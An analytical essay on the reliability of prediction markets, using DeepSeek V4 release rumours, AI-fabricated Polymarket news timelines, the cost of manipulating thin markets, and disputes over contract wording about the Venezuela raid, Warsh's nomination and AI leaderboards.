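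Double counting can't explain all of the 80%, because a single report, counted once from even odds, already gives 75%. The weaker part of the forecast was its allowance for delay. The trader argued that 30 days of "runway" made a slip past the end of March unlikely. But the mid-February date had already slipped by more than two weeks, and a company that misses a launch window can miss it by more than a few days. The Standard's *Waiting for DeepSeek new model to test Chinas AI ambitions* (2026), an AFP news story, quotes an analyst who said that adapting V4 to Chinese chips would take "substantial re-engineering" and could slow development. So the informants may well have described the company's plans accurately in both January and February.

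Each missed date is a reason to trust the next one less. Suppose reported dates for DeepSeek are either good, and hold 80% of the time, or poor, and hold 30% of the time, with even odds. Two misses multiply the odds on "good" by (0.2 ÷ 0.7)², which lowers its probability from 50% to about 8%. The chance that the next reported date holds is then 34%. These inputs are invented, but any reasonable ones give a similar fall, and the Manifold price of 78% in the middle of March is too high to reflect one.

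Polymarket traders were more sceptical, giving a March release about one chance in three around the time that Manifold stood at 64% and then 53%. The Manifold question was slightly easier to satisfy, since an announcement alone would count, but that can't explain a gap of 20 to 30 points. Polymarket's 31 March contract was also larger. It had drawn $371,800 in trading by then, and eventually reached $742,000 from 1,416 traders, according to Struct, a site that records Polymarket's transactions. The Manifold question had 32 traders and 2,700 mana in total. However, the Polymarket prices date from after the early-March window had closed, so they don't show whether traders with money at stake had believed the Financial Times report when it came out.

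The sellers on Manifold double-counted as well. One automated account sold at 64% because V4 had missed "multiple launch windows", and listed mid-February, the Financial Times date of 2 March and the Two Sessions. The last two were the same window, reported in one article. Another comment added 9 March, which rested on an unconfirmed website update. V4 had missed two reported dates, but the sellers counted three or four. Their estimate of about 40% was nonetheless much better than the market's price.

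### Why the April reports held up

Soon after the failures of February and March, the reports became accurate. On 16 March, Gülen (2026) relayed a new date from the Chinese outlet Whale Lab in *DeepSeek V4 and Tencent's new Hunyuan model to launch in April*. On 3 April, The Information expected V4 "in the next few weeks". A week later, CnTechPost published *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026), followed on 20 April by *DeepSeek V4 launch expected this week following researcher's tweet* (2026). DeepSeek released V4 that Friday (Fortune, 2026) as a preview version, which led to disputes on Polymarket over whether a preview counted.

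A trader who had learned in March to ignore every report about V4 would have been wrong in April. By then there was evidence besides the news reports. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of new AI chips to offer the model to their customers, and prices for the chips had risen by about 20%. DeepSeek had also added new modes to its website on 8 April. The chip buyers presumably learned the schedule from DeepSeek, so their orders were not fully independent of the news reports. But a company that spends money based on a launch date has a reason to check it that a website rewriting a newspaper article lacks.

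Traders can also give a rumour too little weight. In 2012, Intrade's price for the Supreme Court's health insurance ruling barely moved while correct rumours about the outcome spread. The weight a rumour deserves depends on how many people know the facts behind it and how likely those facts are to change. The number of outlets repeating it is a poor guide to either.

### Invented news and automated traders

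Outlets that copy a report are at least repeating a real one, but software now also fabricates news, and Polymarket has published some of it beside its own prices. *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) presents an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers downloaded the AI-written news timelines from 152 Polymarket markets with at least $1 million at stake, more than 65,000 entries in all.

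One entry had Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announcing a 2028 run for president, with a link to the Associated Press. She had made no such announcement, and the link was dead. Six weeks later, the timeline had her price falling by 40% after she disclosed a fundraising shortfall, which was also invented. The entries on Josh Shapiro had him losing his bid for re-election in July 2025 and winning it that September. The researchers sent the Associated Press 353 links from the timelines, and a spokesperson confirmed that none was a genuine AP story. The errors were concentrated in election markets. Polymarket labels the feature experimental and tells users it isn't trading advice.

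Another entry in Polymarket's timeline repeats the pattern of the DeepSeek rumour. On 23 May the Financial Times reported that the United States and Iran were "edging closer" to an agreement, and that Trump put the chances at 50/50. Pravda Trump, a website in a pro-Russian network, reported this as a finished deal. The timeline then presented the deal as the Financial Times' own news, with a link to Pravda Trump. A trader who trusted the entry would have thought the deal was certain rather than possible.

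The timelines also give reasons for price movements. The movements come from real trades, but some of the reasons are events that never happened. A trader who sees the price jump and reads the invented cause could buy because of it, pushing the price up further. The Tow Center found invented events next to the prices, but it did not establish that anyone traded on them. In markets this large, other traders would have a strong incentive to check a sensational headline before trading on it.

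Even a reader who knows that some reports are false, but not which ones, has to give every report less weight. Suppose a genuine report would appear 30% of the time if a release were coming and 10% of the time if it weren't, the same 3-to-1 evidence as in the earlier example. If a machine also invents such a report 20% of the time in either case, the figures become 50% and 30%, and a report multiplies the odds by only 1.67. Starting from even odds, one report now raises the probability to 62.5% instead of 75%, and three independent reports raise it to 82% instead of 96%.

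False and premature stories about V4 circulated in the same way. On 11 March gentic.news' *DeepSeek V4 Emerges* (2026), which carries an "AI-Generated" label, described the model as apparently about to come out. A month later, 13 days before the launch, insidejob's *Daily Summary* (2026), a digest of AI news, listed V4 among the models that had "shipped" in March and gave a price for using it. prediction-markets-site.pages.dev's *DeepSeek V4 released by April 15?* (2026) showed a Polymarket price of 61.5% beside commentary that told readers to watch for news in the first half of 2025, long before the contract's deadline. A person or program searching for confirmation of a rumour in March or April 2026 could have found plenty of it.

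Automated accounts were certainly trading. Manifold marks them with a robot symbol, which appears beside the purchase at 80% and the later sales at 64%, 48% and 78%. If many such accounts ran similar language models on similar search results, they would tend to make the same mistake at the same time, and their purchases would look like agreement among many informed traders. On the V4 question, however, automated accounts traded on both sides. One overrated the rumour, and at least one other bet against it in mid-March, after two purchases of 200 mana each had pushed the price back to 78%. The account that bet against the rumour had found no new information to explain the rise.

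## Does thin trading create false confidence?

In mid-March, two purchases of 200 mana each pushed the DeepSeek V4 contract back to 78% without any news. In a market that small, one person can set a confident price that hardly anyone else believes. Thin trading could therefore cause collapses if small purchases can push a price to 95% and other traders are slow to push it back.

### The cost of reaching 95%

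Kalshi and Polymarket each run an order book, a list of unfilled offers to buy and sell. A new order trades at once if it matches an offer on the list, and otherwise joins the list, as Rothschild and Sethi explain in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2015).

Suppose the best offer to buy a release contract is 48 cents. Sellers are offering 100 contracts at 52 cents, 150 at 60, 100 at 75 and 50 at 90, and the next seller wants 96. The displayed price is halfway between 48 and 52, or 50%. A trader buys all 400 contracts for $262, then offers 94 cents for one more. The displayed price becomes 95%, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that one trader moved it there by spending $262.

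Many real markets are about this thin. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined 7,466 markets on the 2026 congressional races, with data up to 10 August. In 69% of those with less than $10,000 of trading and a current order book, $100 would have moved the price by 5 cents or more. Total trading volume is a poor guide to how easily a price moves, because it counts past trades, and the people who made them may have no offers in the order book now.

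Other markets replace the list with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it with each purchase. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* mentions the best-known design, Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. The program keeps a running total, which depends on the number of "yes" contracts (*Y*) and "no" contracts (*N*) it has sold:

total = b · ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

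A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises the total. The "yes" price is e^(Y/b) divided by the sum in brackets. Buying "yes" leaves *N* unchanged, so the sum grows in proportion to 1/(1 − p), and moving the price from p₀ to p₁ costs:

cost = b · ln((1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁))

The constant *b* sets the market depth. If *b* is 100, moving the price from 50% to 95% costs 100 × ln(0.50/0.05), or about 230. The buyer receives 294 contracts, so she gains 64 if the event happens and loses 230 if it doesn't. Buying "no" to lower the price from p₀ to p₁ costs b · ln(p₀/p₁).

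| Price reached | Cost of pushing it up from 50% | Cost of pushing it back to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 69 | 41 |
| 90% | 161 | 59 |
| 95% | 230 | 64 |
| 99% | 391 | 68 |

A wrong price of 95% survives because traders earn so little by correcting it. Sceptics don't need much money to do so, since pushing the price back down costs less than pushing it up did. If the true chance is 85%, a trader who buys "no" until the price falls to 85% spends $11 and can expect a profit of $7. Few people will research a product launch for $7. If the liquidity parameter *b* were 10,000 instead of 100, the same correction would cost about $1,100 and earn an expected $700, which might be worth an evening's work. Pushing the price from 50% to 95% would then cost $23,000.

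In a field experiment on how long such distortions last, *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi made random trades in 817 markets and recorded the price every hour. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more volume or an outside source of probabilities were harder to move. The experiment ran on Manifold, according to *Crowds Believe in You*, so traders couldn't earn cash for correcting prices. Real money should speed up corrections, but the experiment didn't measure by how much.

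### Why a 97% price is slow to move

Even in a deep market, few people are willing to bet against extreme prices. Suppose an outcome stands at 97%, so that "no" sells for 3 cents, while the true chance of "no" is 5%. Buying "no" has an expected return of 67%, but the buyer loses 19 times in 20.

The Kelly rule gives the stake that maximises the long-run growth of a bankroll. For a contract that costs *c* dollars and pays $1 with probability *q*, the stake is (q − c) / (1 − c) of the bankroll. For a 3-cent contract with a 5% chance of paying out, that is 0.02/0.97, or about 2%, which is about $206 on a $10,000 bankroll. A fee of one cent a contract would roughly halve the stake.

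Small stakes matter less than they seem to, because "no" contracts are so cheap. The $206 buys about 6,900 of them, and buyers of "yes" must put up about $6,700 to match. A handful of sceptics could hold the "yes" price down if they were sure that the chance of "no" was 5% and not 3%, but it is hard to be sure. Someone who makes 20 such bets has a 36% chance of losing them all even if she is right. After 100 bets she should have five wins if she is right and three if the market is right, a difference that luck can easily produce. Many of these contracts also take months to settle, so 100 bets could take years.

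Locked-up money has the opposite effect, because it can keep prices below 100% even when nobody doubts the outcome. A trader who buys a contract for 97 cents, certain that it will pay $1, earns 3 cents but can't use the 97 cents until the contract settles. If that takes a year, her return is 3.1%, and she may be able to earn more elsewhere at no risk. For months in 2025, "no" traded at around 96 cents on Polymarket's question of whether Jesus Christ would return that year.

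Gebele and Matthes use that example in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) to argue that a price is a probability multiplied by a discount for waiting. They estimated the discount from markets in which one side stayed at 90 cents or more for at least seven straight days. Traders seemed to require a return of 3% to 7% a year, depending on the estimation method. At 4.4%, a contract certain to pay $1 in a year would sell for about 96 cents.

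Among outcomes priced at 90 cents or more, the average payout exceeded the price by another 1.7 cents for every additional 100 days until settlement. Adjusting for the discount shrank that slope by 48% to 88%. Kalshi pays interest on customers' balances, and its prices for near-certain outcomes stayed closer to a dollar than Polymarket's, as the theory predicts, although the two exchanges differ in many other ways.

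Gebele and Matthes left out markets whose prices later reversed sharply. That is reasonable for measuring the cost of waiting, but it means their data can't be used to estimate how often near-certain prices turn out wrong. Their result does explain why a confident price can be too low. Having to lock up money until a market resolves deters people who would buy the favourite but barely affects sceptics, who pay only 3 cents. Near-certain outcomes on Kalshi and Polymarket are slightly underpriced, which suggests that this cost, together with traders' preference for long shots, has usually outweighed the reluctance to bet against favourites.

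### A few large traders

Markets with a lot of money in them can still depend on a few people. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that 39,820 Polymarket wallets bet on the congressional races, and that 1% of them, about 400, accounted for 68% of the volume. Ten wallets accounted for 17%. Four fifths of the markets had 100 wallets or fewer, and only ten had reached 1,000, according to the group's press release. One person can own several wallets, so the number of people may be smaller.

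The pattern extends beyond elections. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) covers 1.2 billion Polymarket trades made between November 2022 and April 2026. The top 1% of addresses posting offers accounted for 84% of the volume on that side of the trades, and the top 1% of addresses accepting them accounted for 70% on the other side.

When a few accounts do most of the trading, they aren't necessarily betting on their opinions. Rothschild and Sethi had data on every trade in Intrade's market on the 2012 US presidential election, which drew 6,300 accounts. The 63 most active accounts, the top 1%, made up 67% of the volume, almost the same share as in the midterm markets. The busiest account bought or sold nearly 4 million contracts but had no view on who would win. It sold contracts on all 22 listed candidates almost simultaneously, at prices that guaranteed a profit, and never had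 more than $9,877 at risk. Some of the ten largest midterm wallets, which bet on 426 of the 470 seats, may be doing something similar.

The trader behind the second-busiest account bought contracts on Mitt Romney and sold contracts on Barack Obama throughout the campaign, whether out of conviction or for some other purpose, and supplied about a third of the money bet on Romney in the last two weeks. On the afternoon of election day, the order book contained bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30% and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71%. Pushing Obama's price above 71% would have required buying all the Obama contracts on offer, which would have taken over $100,000, and nobody could transfer money to Intrade at short notice.

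Obama's price on Intrade therefore stayed near 70% for hours while it rose on Betfair, a rival British exchange. The trader spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes to keep the Intrade price there. The trader withdrew at about 9 p.m. Eastern time, as voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls, and Intrade's price quickly jumped to Betfair's level. The account lost almost $7 million in all.

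Rothschild and Sethi suspect the bet was meant to keep up the morale, donations or turnout of Romney's supporters, though they can't rule out that it was sincere. Romney contracts were consistently cheaper on Betfair, which makes a sincere bet less likely, although Betfair was harder for Americans to use.

The trader who held up Romney's price on Intrade in 2012 made the market too doubtful about Obama's victory, though the case is often used as an argument against trusting confident prices. Creating false certainty the same way would cost more, because holding a price up means buying every contract that others want to sell, and each one costs about 29 cents at Romney's price but 95 cents at a near-certain one. The manipulator's losses can also attract better-informed traders, who profit by correcting the price. *Crowds Believe in You* cites research in which attempted manipulation improved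 accuracy for this reason. Intrade's forecasts over the 2012 campaign were about as well calibrated as sophisticated poll averages.

A large trader can also be right. In 2024 a French trader known as Théo had $42 million in outstanding bets on a Republican victory, spread over four Polymarket accounts, and at one point held more than 20% of the "yes" contracts on Donald Trump, according to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* His bets paid out. If a market depends on one trader, its forecast is only as reliable as that trader's research, however much money is involved.

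### Are deeper markets more accurate?

In the 2024 election, thinner trading seemed to go with better predictions. Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, studied more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges over the last five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of markets on PredictIt, a much smaller exchange than Polymarket, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, the largest.

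That ranking is weak evidence about depth, because the exchanges listed different questions, some harder than others. Kalshi's spokesman objected that the right test is calibration, and he had a point. Clinton answered that accuracy wasn't the paper's main subject. He was more interested in contracts that should have moved together and didn't. Identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges, and their daily price changes were only weakly related. Opportunities to profit from the gaps were most common in the last two weeks, when trading was heaviest. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, prices tended to reverse one day's change the next day. Contracts on a Democratic win by 6 to 7 points and a Republican win by the same margin sometimes moved in the same direction.

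If two exchanges price the same contract at 60% and 66%, at least one of them is wrong, and you can't tell which from their trading volumes. Prices on deep exchanges do seem to react to news first, but they can still move too far. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) compared nine betting platforms during the same election and attributed nearly 85% of price discovery (roughly, the share of lasting price changes that began on each platform) to Polymarket and Betfair.

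*Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Tetlock, 2008) tests this more directly. Tetlock recorded order books on the betting exchange TradeSports every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006. He sorted one-day contracts on sports and stock indices by the gap between the best buying and selling offers, by market depth and by volume. The favourite–longshot bias was about as large in the heavily traded contracts as in the others, and sometimes larger.

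Tetlock then estimated how trading conditions affected the price. In a typical case, a financial contract with a 2-point gap between buyers' and sellers' offers was priced at 75, and one with a 4-point gap at 83. The less liquid contract had the more extreme price, as you would expect if thin trading created false confidence, but less liquid contracts were no worse calibrated, so the extra confidence seems to have been justified. His explanation is that heavily traded markets contain many careless standing offers, which better-informed traders must use up before the price can move. The study can't settle the question for thin markets, though, because Tetlock dropped contracts with less than $100 of trading or a gap above 10 points, and no contract lasted longer than a day.

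Le's results on trade size also count against the idea that large bets make prices overconfident. A calibration slope above 1 means that favourites win more often than their prices imply. For political contracts on Kalshi, Le found a slope of 1.74 in trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 in trades of a single contract. If the intercept is zero, outcomes bought at 80 cents would have won about 92% of the time in the large trades and 84% in the single-contract trades, so the prices in the large trades were too cautious. On Polymarket the difference was smaller, and it could have been chance once he grouped trades by market. Trade size is also different from depth, since a large order can go through in a thin market and move the price a long way.

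Two studies of Polymarket give conflicting evidence on whether thinly traded markets are less accurate. In *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) compared prices a week before settlement with outcomes in 679 of the 1,000 largest markets by volume. Prices differed from outcomes by an average of about 8 points in the quarter of markets with the most money, trades and wallets, and by about 18 points in the rest. But Qin and Yang found that in 1,019 resolved markets, those with a wider gap between buying and selling prices had lower Brier scores, meaning better forecasts.

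Qin and Yang attribute the accuracy of obscure markets to specialists, who trade in them while casual bettors stay away. Another possible explanation is that many obscure questions have obvious answers. Neither study separates traders' judgment from the difficulty of the questions, because an event with a true chance of 50% produces a large error however well traders price it.

*Asterisk* tried to reduce this problem by comparing similar markets on the same platform. Among markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of its sample, those with heavier trading were more accurate. In shorter markets there was no statistically significant link. The result for longer markets is the best evidence that volume helps, and it fits the slow corrections in the Manifold experiment, since a long-lived market gives sceptics time to arrive if there is enough money to attract them. But traders can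 also exchange large sums on outcomes that hardly anyone expects, as they did with $238 million of contracts on whether Judy Shelton would be nominated as Fed chair.

### Thin and deep markets at 90% and above

Near-certain prices have failed in both thinly and heavily traded markets. Kevin Hassett traded at 90% on tiny ForecastEx and 81% on the larger Kalshi market, a gap consistent with false confidence from thin trading. But the Wisconsin primary was heavily traded, and prices on both big exchanges also made Francesca Hong a near-certain winner. More traders would have added money to that market, but they would have relied on the same polls.

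Prices in another deep market were wrong about whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's supreme leader by 28 February 2026. The contract was among the most heavily traded in Mancino and colleagues' sample. A week before the deadline "yes" stood at 1.9%, so traders gave a 98% chance that he would still be leader, and he wasn't. Traders without access to military plans couldn't have corrected that price, however much money they had.

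No study settles whether thin markets fail more often at near-certain prices. Le excluded trades above 95 cents, Gebele and Matthes excluded the reversals, and both Tetlock and Bürgi and colleagues excluded the thinnest contracts. The broadest evidence is Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's Polymarket study. Near-certain purchases in that study still made a small gain when every contract counted equally, which gives small markets most of the weight. The average small market was therefore not overconfident, although the gain includes contracts bought minutes before the result.

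A proper test would take every contract that stood at 90% or more a week before settlement, sort them by market depth on that day and count the failures in each group. If deep markets failed 5% of the time and thin ones 7%, a study would need about 2,200 unrelated contracts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Polymarket alone has enough contracts. Depth is difficult to measure, though, because the blockchain that settles Polymarket's trades records completed trades but not unfilled offers. Researchers would need order books that someone saved at the time, as Tetlock did every half hour.

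## When does a forecast fail on the wording of the question?

Even in a deep market, a trader can forecast an event correctly and still lose by misreading the contract. A "yes" bet on the release of a new AI model loses the same amount whether the company never releases the model or releases it in a form that the resolution rules exclude.

A "yes" price should reflect both the chance that the event happens and the chance that it counts under the question's rules. If a trader is 98% sure that a company will launch a model by the deadline, and 90% sure that the launch will meet the rules, she should pay about 88 cents (0.98 × 0.90). A price of 95 cents would make sense only if she were 97% sure that the launch would count. The wording can also make a confident "no" correct when something happens that many people would call a "yes".

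### Who decides whether it happened?

Kalshi settles its own contracts. On Manifold, the person who opened a question normally settles it, and can add to the rules while people are trading. On 9 March 2026, the day users spotted "V4 Lite" on DeepSeek's website, the creator of one Manifold question about DeepSeek V4 decided that a Lite release alone would not count. On Polymarket, token holders vote on repeated disputes, but the company can publish a note on how it reads a contract, even after the event.

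While a market's resolution is disputed, its price is a forecast of the ruling. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes a market that stalled in June because the contract called for a "permanent" peace and the agreement was an interim one. A trader who knew everything about the negotiations still would not have known how the voters deciding the dispute would interpret "permanent".

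Sports bets rarely fail on the wording of the question. QOSHE's *When Prediction Markets Can't Agree on Reality* (2026) contrasts them with bets on world events: basketball has referees and official scores, and Polymarket's rules for a single game cover postponement and cancellation. No referee decides whether an invasion has happened or an AI model has launched.

### A captured president and no invasion

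On 3 January 2026, US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, at his home in Caracas. Polymarket had contracts on several versions of that event, and they resolved differently.

The contract on Maduro losing power by 31 January paid out. Brow reports in *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as 'No'* that one anonymous account had bought it at an average of 7 cents, which implied about a 93% chance that he would stay. That consensus collapsed for reasons unrelated to the contract's wording. The account made more than $400,000, according to Fortune (2026), and its timing led to suspicions of insider trading. A separate contract on US forces entering Venezuela also settled as "yes".

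Polymarket's contracts on whether the US would "invade" Venezuela had drawn more than $10.5 million, including $6.24 million on the contract with a 31 January deadline. A "Yes" resolution required a military offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". After the raid, Donald Trump said that the US would "run" the country. Polymarket then added a note that this remark, made while talks with the Venezuelan government continued, did not by itself make the capture an invasion. Quartz reported that "Yes" fell below 5%.

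Traders accused Polymarket of changing the meaning of the bet. The wording supports the company more than they acknowledged, since a raid in which troops remove one man and leave is not obviously an attempt to hold territory. But the rule depended on intention, and a president's promise to run the country is evidence of that. The company also seems to have described its test in different ways. Slashdot's *Polymarket Refuses To Pay Bets That US Would 'Invade' Venezuela*, which relays a Financial Times report, gives the condition as the US military taking control of territory, which is stricter than intending to take control.

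A trader who bought "no" in December because she thought the US would never use force in Venezuela was wrong about that but still made money. A calibration study would count her bet as a good forecast.

### Nominated in January, or in March?

Trump announced Kevin Warsh as his choice for Fed chair on 30 January 2026. Polymarket ran a series of markets, each with a different deadline, on when Warsh would be "formally nominated". According to Accrue's *Kevin Warsh formally nominated as Fed Chair by...?*, a page on a site that tracks prediction-market traders, "yes" required the White House to submit a nomination message to the Senate by the deadline. Rugaber (2026), in *White House formally nominates Kevin Warsh to be next Federal Reserve chair*, reports that the White House did so on 4 March, 33 days after the announcement.

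Accrue's *Will Kevin Warsh be formally nominated to be Chair* and its pages for the other dates list the prices some leading traders paid. The table uses purchases of both "yes" and "no" to show how high the price of "yes" once was.

| Deadline | Volume | Highest "yes" price among the listed purchases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | $184,000 | 83 cents (from a "no" at 16.6) | No |
| 6 February | $77,000 | 41 cents (from a "no" at 59) | No |
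| 18 February | $993,000 | 14 cents | No |
| 28 February | $391,000 | 96 cents | No |
| 31 March | $201,000 | – | Yes |

The 28 February contract was therefore a collapse, though the purchases are undated and the price may have stayed at 96 cents only briefly. All four February contracts would have paid out if the rules had counted Trump's announcement. Wording was only part of the cause. The rules made the outcome depend on how fast the White House sent the papers, and traders who had read the rules could still have misjudged that.

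The exchanges also disagreed about the last step of the nomination. According to DeFi Rate, on 4 March Polymarket settled its main market on the nominee once the White House had submitted Warsh's name, while Kalshi waited for proof that the Senate had received it. So "nominated" could mean announced, sent or received, depending on the contract.

### The best AI model of August 2025

Polymarket's contracts on which company would have the best AI model at the end of August 2025 drew $7.5 million. According to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, "best" meant the highest score on Chatbot Arena at noon Eastern time on 31 August, with a setting called style control switched off. A tie would go to the company that came first in the alphabet, so Google would beat OpenAI.

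Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, much like chess ratings. Voters tend to favour longer answers with headings, lists and bold type. Style control estimates how much these features contribute to a model's score and removes that effect. The site's default table applied style control, but the contract used the scores without it.

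A small difference in presentation can reverse the order of two models. Suppose voters would prefer model A to model B 51% of the time if the answers looked alike. On the Arena's scale, A would lead by about 7 points in the table with style control. If B's longer, tidier answers win 51% of the actual votes, B leads by about 7 points in the table without style control, and both tables are correct.

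OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August. The following week CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported that the high-reasoning version ranked first on LMArena across all categories. Yet the OpenAI contract settled as "no" and Google's as "yes". Style control is the most likely reason, though votes cast later in August could also have changed the ranking.

Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists one trader who bought "no" at 26.8 cents, which puts OpenAI at about 73 cents, and another who bought it at 97.8 cents, which puts OpenAI at about 2. By those prices, OpenAI was a strong favourite that failed. The list has no dates, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came on launch day. Someone who had bought OpenAI at 73 cents because she expected GPT-5 to top the leaderboard would have lost her money even after CSET confirmed her forecast.

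Polymarket has since changed what it measures. Struct's *Will DeepSeek have the best AI model at the end of April* shows that the April 2026 contracts still used the score with style control off. By August 2026, according to Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?*, one market instead used the "Rank" column on a separate page for results without style control, and asked for the best model rather than the best company. Claude Opus 5 stood at 53% on its "high" setting and 45% on its "max" setting. Both are Anthropic models, so Anthropic would have stood near 98% in a market on the best company, even though the market on the best model was almost evenly split.

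### When is a preview a release?

DeepSeek launched V4 on 24 April 2026, after earlier rumoured dates had passed. It called the models, V4 Pro and V4 Flash, previews. Polymarket's rules excluded "experimental or preview releases" and gave "V4-Preview" as an example, so some traders argued that V4 had not yet come out. Coinlive counted three rounds of UMA disputes on launch day.

The rules excluded lite versions, specialised models and previews "that are not positioned as the new V flagship model", and the dispute was over whether that final condition applied to the whole list. If it did, a preview of the new flagship qualified, but if all previews were excluded, the launch did not count. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026) described the models as "preview versions of a new flagship", which fit both the exclusion of previews and the exception for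 the flagship.

The "yes" side appears to have won. Struct recorded the last trades in the "by 15 May" contract at 99.9 cents for "yes", after 487 traders had exchanged $273,000 in contracts. A contract on a release on exactly 11 May last traded at 0.1 cents. Those prices make sense only if traders expected the April launch to count, because the model was still labelled a preview on both dates. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that an official V4 Flash later replaced the preview, and its name, V4-Flash-0731, suggests a date of 31 July.

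The settlement looks right, because DeepSeek's next flagship became available to the public in April and the rules accepted even an open beta. But a trader who was sure of the date still had to predict how token holders would interpret a subordinate clause.

One ruling also affected every contract in the ladder. If the voters had excluded the preview, "by 30 April", "by 15 May" and a contract on 24 April would all have failed because of one sentence they shared, and their confident prices would have collapsed.

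### Names, access, leaderboards and "AGI"

AI questions are unusually exposed to this risk because the company being forecast often controls the words that settle the question. By contrast, a governor who signs a bill has still signed it if the bill is renamed. DeepSeek could have called the same model V4, V4 Preview or V3.5, and under the rules V3.5 would not have counted. A trader pricing a release therefore has to forecast what the company will call the model as well as when it will be ready.

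Question writers try to keep forecasts from failing on wording. One GPT-5 contract recorded by Struct accepted either a product named GPT-5 or a recognised successor to GPT-4, and excluded GPT-4.5. Accepting a successor protects "yes" buyers if the name changes, but someone must then judge what people recognise as a successor. Even a product with the expected name can differ from what forecasters had in mind. CSET noted that OpenAI released GPT-5 as a system of several models, with a program choosing which one answers each question.

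A company may also release a model in stages, first to a few partners, then through a waiting list, and only later to everyone. The V4 rules counted an open beta or an open rolling waiting list but not a closed beta. If a company announced a model on 30 March and opened it to the public on 2 April, a question like Manifold's, which accepted an announcement, would settle as "yes" for March, while a Polymarket contract for 31 March would settle as "no". The two prices could therefore differ for good reason, and their average would not estimate the probability of either event.

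Leaderboards add a further problem, because the people who run them can revise the method after traders have bought. A contract that names one column of one table at one time avoids arguments about what "best" means. But it then depends on a setting that most readers have never heard of, and on a website that may change its default display, its columns or its address.

Careful reading before the event finds only some of these wording problems. In *Polymarket Settlement-Risk Predictor*, AdamDBS trained a small language model to predict from a market's text whether anyone would dispute the settlement. Given one disputed and one undisputed market, the model rated the disputed one riskier about 97% of the time when the markets resembled its training data, but only 70% of the time on markets from a month later. A much larger model got 66% on the later markets, and guessing would get 50%. This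 is a single test by one developer, and it measures disputes rather than wrong rulings. The V4 case also suggests that careful reading can miss problems, since the author of the rules had foreseen the word "preview" and the launch caused a dispute anyway.

"AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, is harder to settle than any of these, because researchers disagree about what would qualify. A contract that pays if a company announces AGI lets that company decide the outcome. A contract tied to a test, such as a benchmark score, is easy to settle, but a price of 95% then gives only the chance that some model passes the test. Critics could accept the result and still deny that the model is AGI. If the contract relies on a consensus of credible reporting, as the V4 rules did for extra verification, traders would have to guess whether journalists will agree on what counts as AGI when the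 researchers they interview don't.

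## How reliable are confident forecasts of AI model releases?

Even when a release contract is clearly worded, its price depends on a date the company can change without notice. In December 2025, traders were about 90% sure that OpenAI would release GPT-5.2 on the 9th, but it came out on the 11th. Most other near-certain prices on release contracts turned out right, but several were from the last day or two before a launch, when there was little left to forecast.

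### The record from GPT-5 to GPT-6

The summer 2025 prices come from Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*. The 24 March 2026 prices come from PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026), and the mid and late April prices from Miller's *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (2026). For the two Gemini contracts, Accrue and Orrery's *Will Gemini 3.2 be released on May 19?* give the final price and the last recorded change, so the table subtracts the change from the final price. The July GPT-6 price comes from *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026), published by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, and the August prices come from Polymarket and Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?*. Nearly all the contracts traded on Polymarket, but PredictMarketCap also follows Kalshi and doesn't always name the exchange.

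| Contract | "Yes" price | Date of price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 by 10 August 2025 | 75% | Early August | Released 7 August |
| OpenAI web browser by end of 2025 | 74% | Early August | Released |
| Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 | About 65% | Before the last change | Released that day |
| GPT-5.2 on 9 December 2025 | Near 90% | Until 7 December | Missed by two days |
| GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 | 87%, then 91% | From 8 December | Released that day |
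| Claude 5 by 31 March 2026 | 3.6% | 24 March | Not released |
| GPT-5.5 by 23 April 2026 | 64%, then 93% | 16 and 23 April | Released 23 April |
| GPT-5.5 by 30 April 2026 | 58%, then 98.9% | 24 March and 23 April | Released 23 April |
| GPT-5.5 by 30 June 2026 | 89.3%, then 99.4% | 24 March and 23 April | Released 23 April |
| Gemini 3.2 on 19 May 2026 | About 92% | Before the last change | Released that day |
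| GPT-6 by 31 August 2026 | 59%, then 1% | August | Missed by three days |
| GPT-6 by 15 September 2026 | 12% at its lowest | August | Released 3 September |
| GPT-6 by 30 September 2026 | 78%, then 36% | July and August | Released 3 September |
| GPT-6 by 31 December 2026 | 84% | August | Released 3 September |

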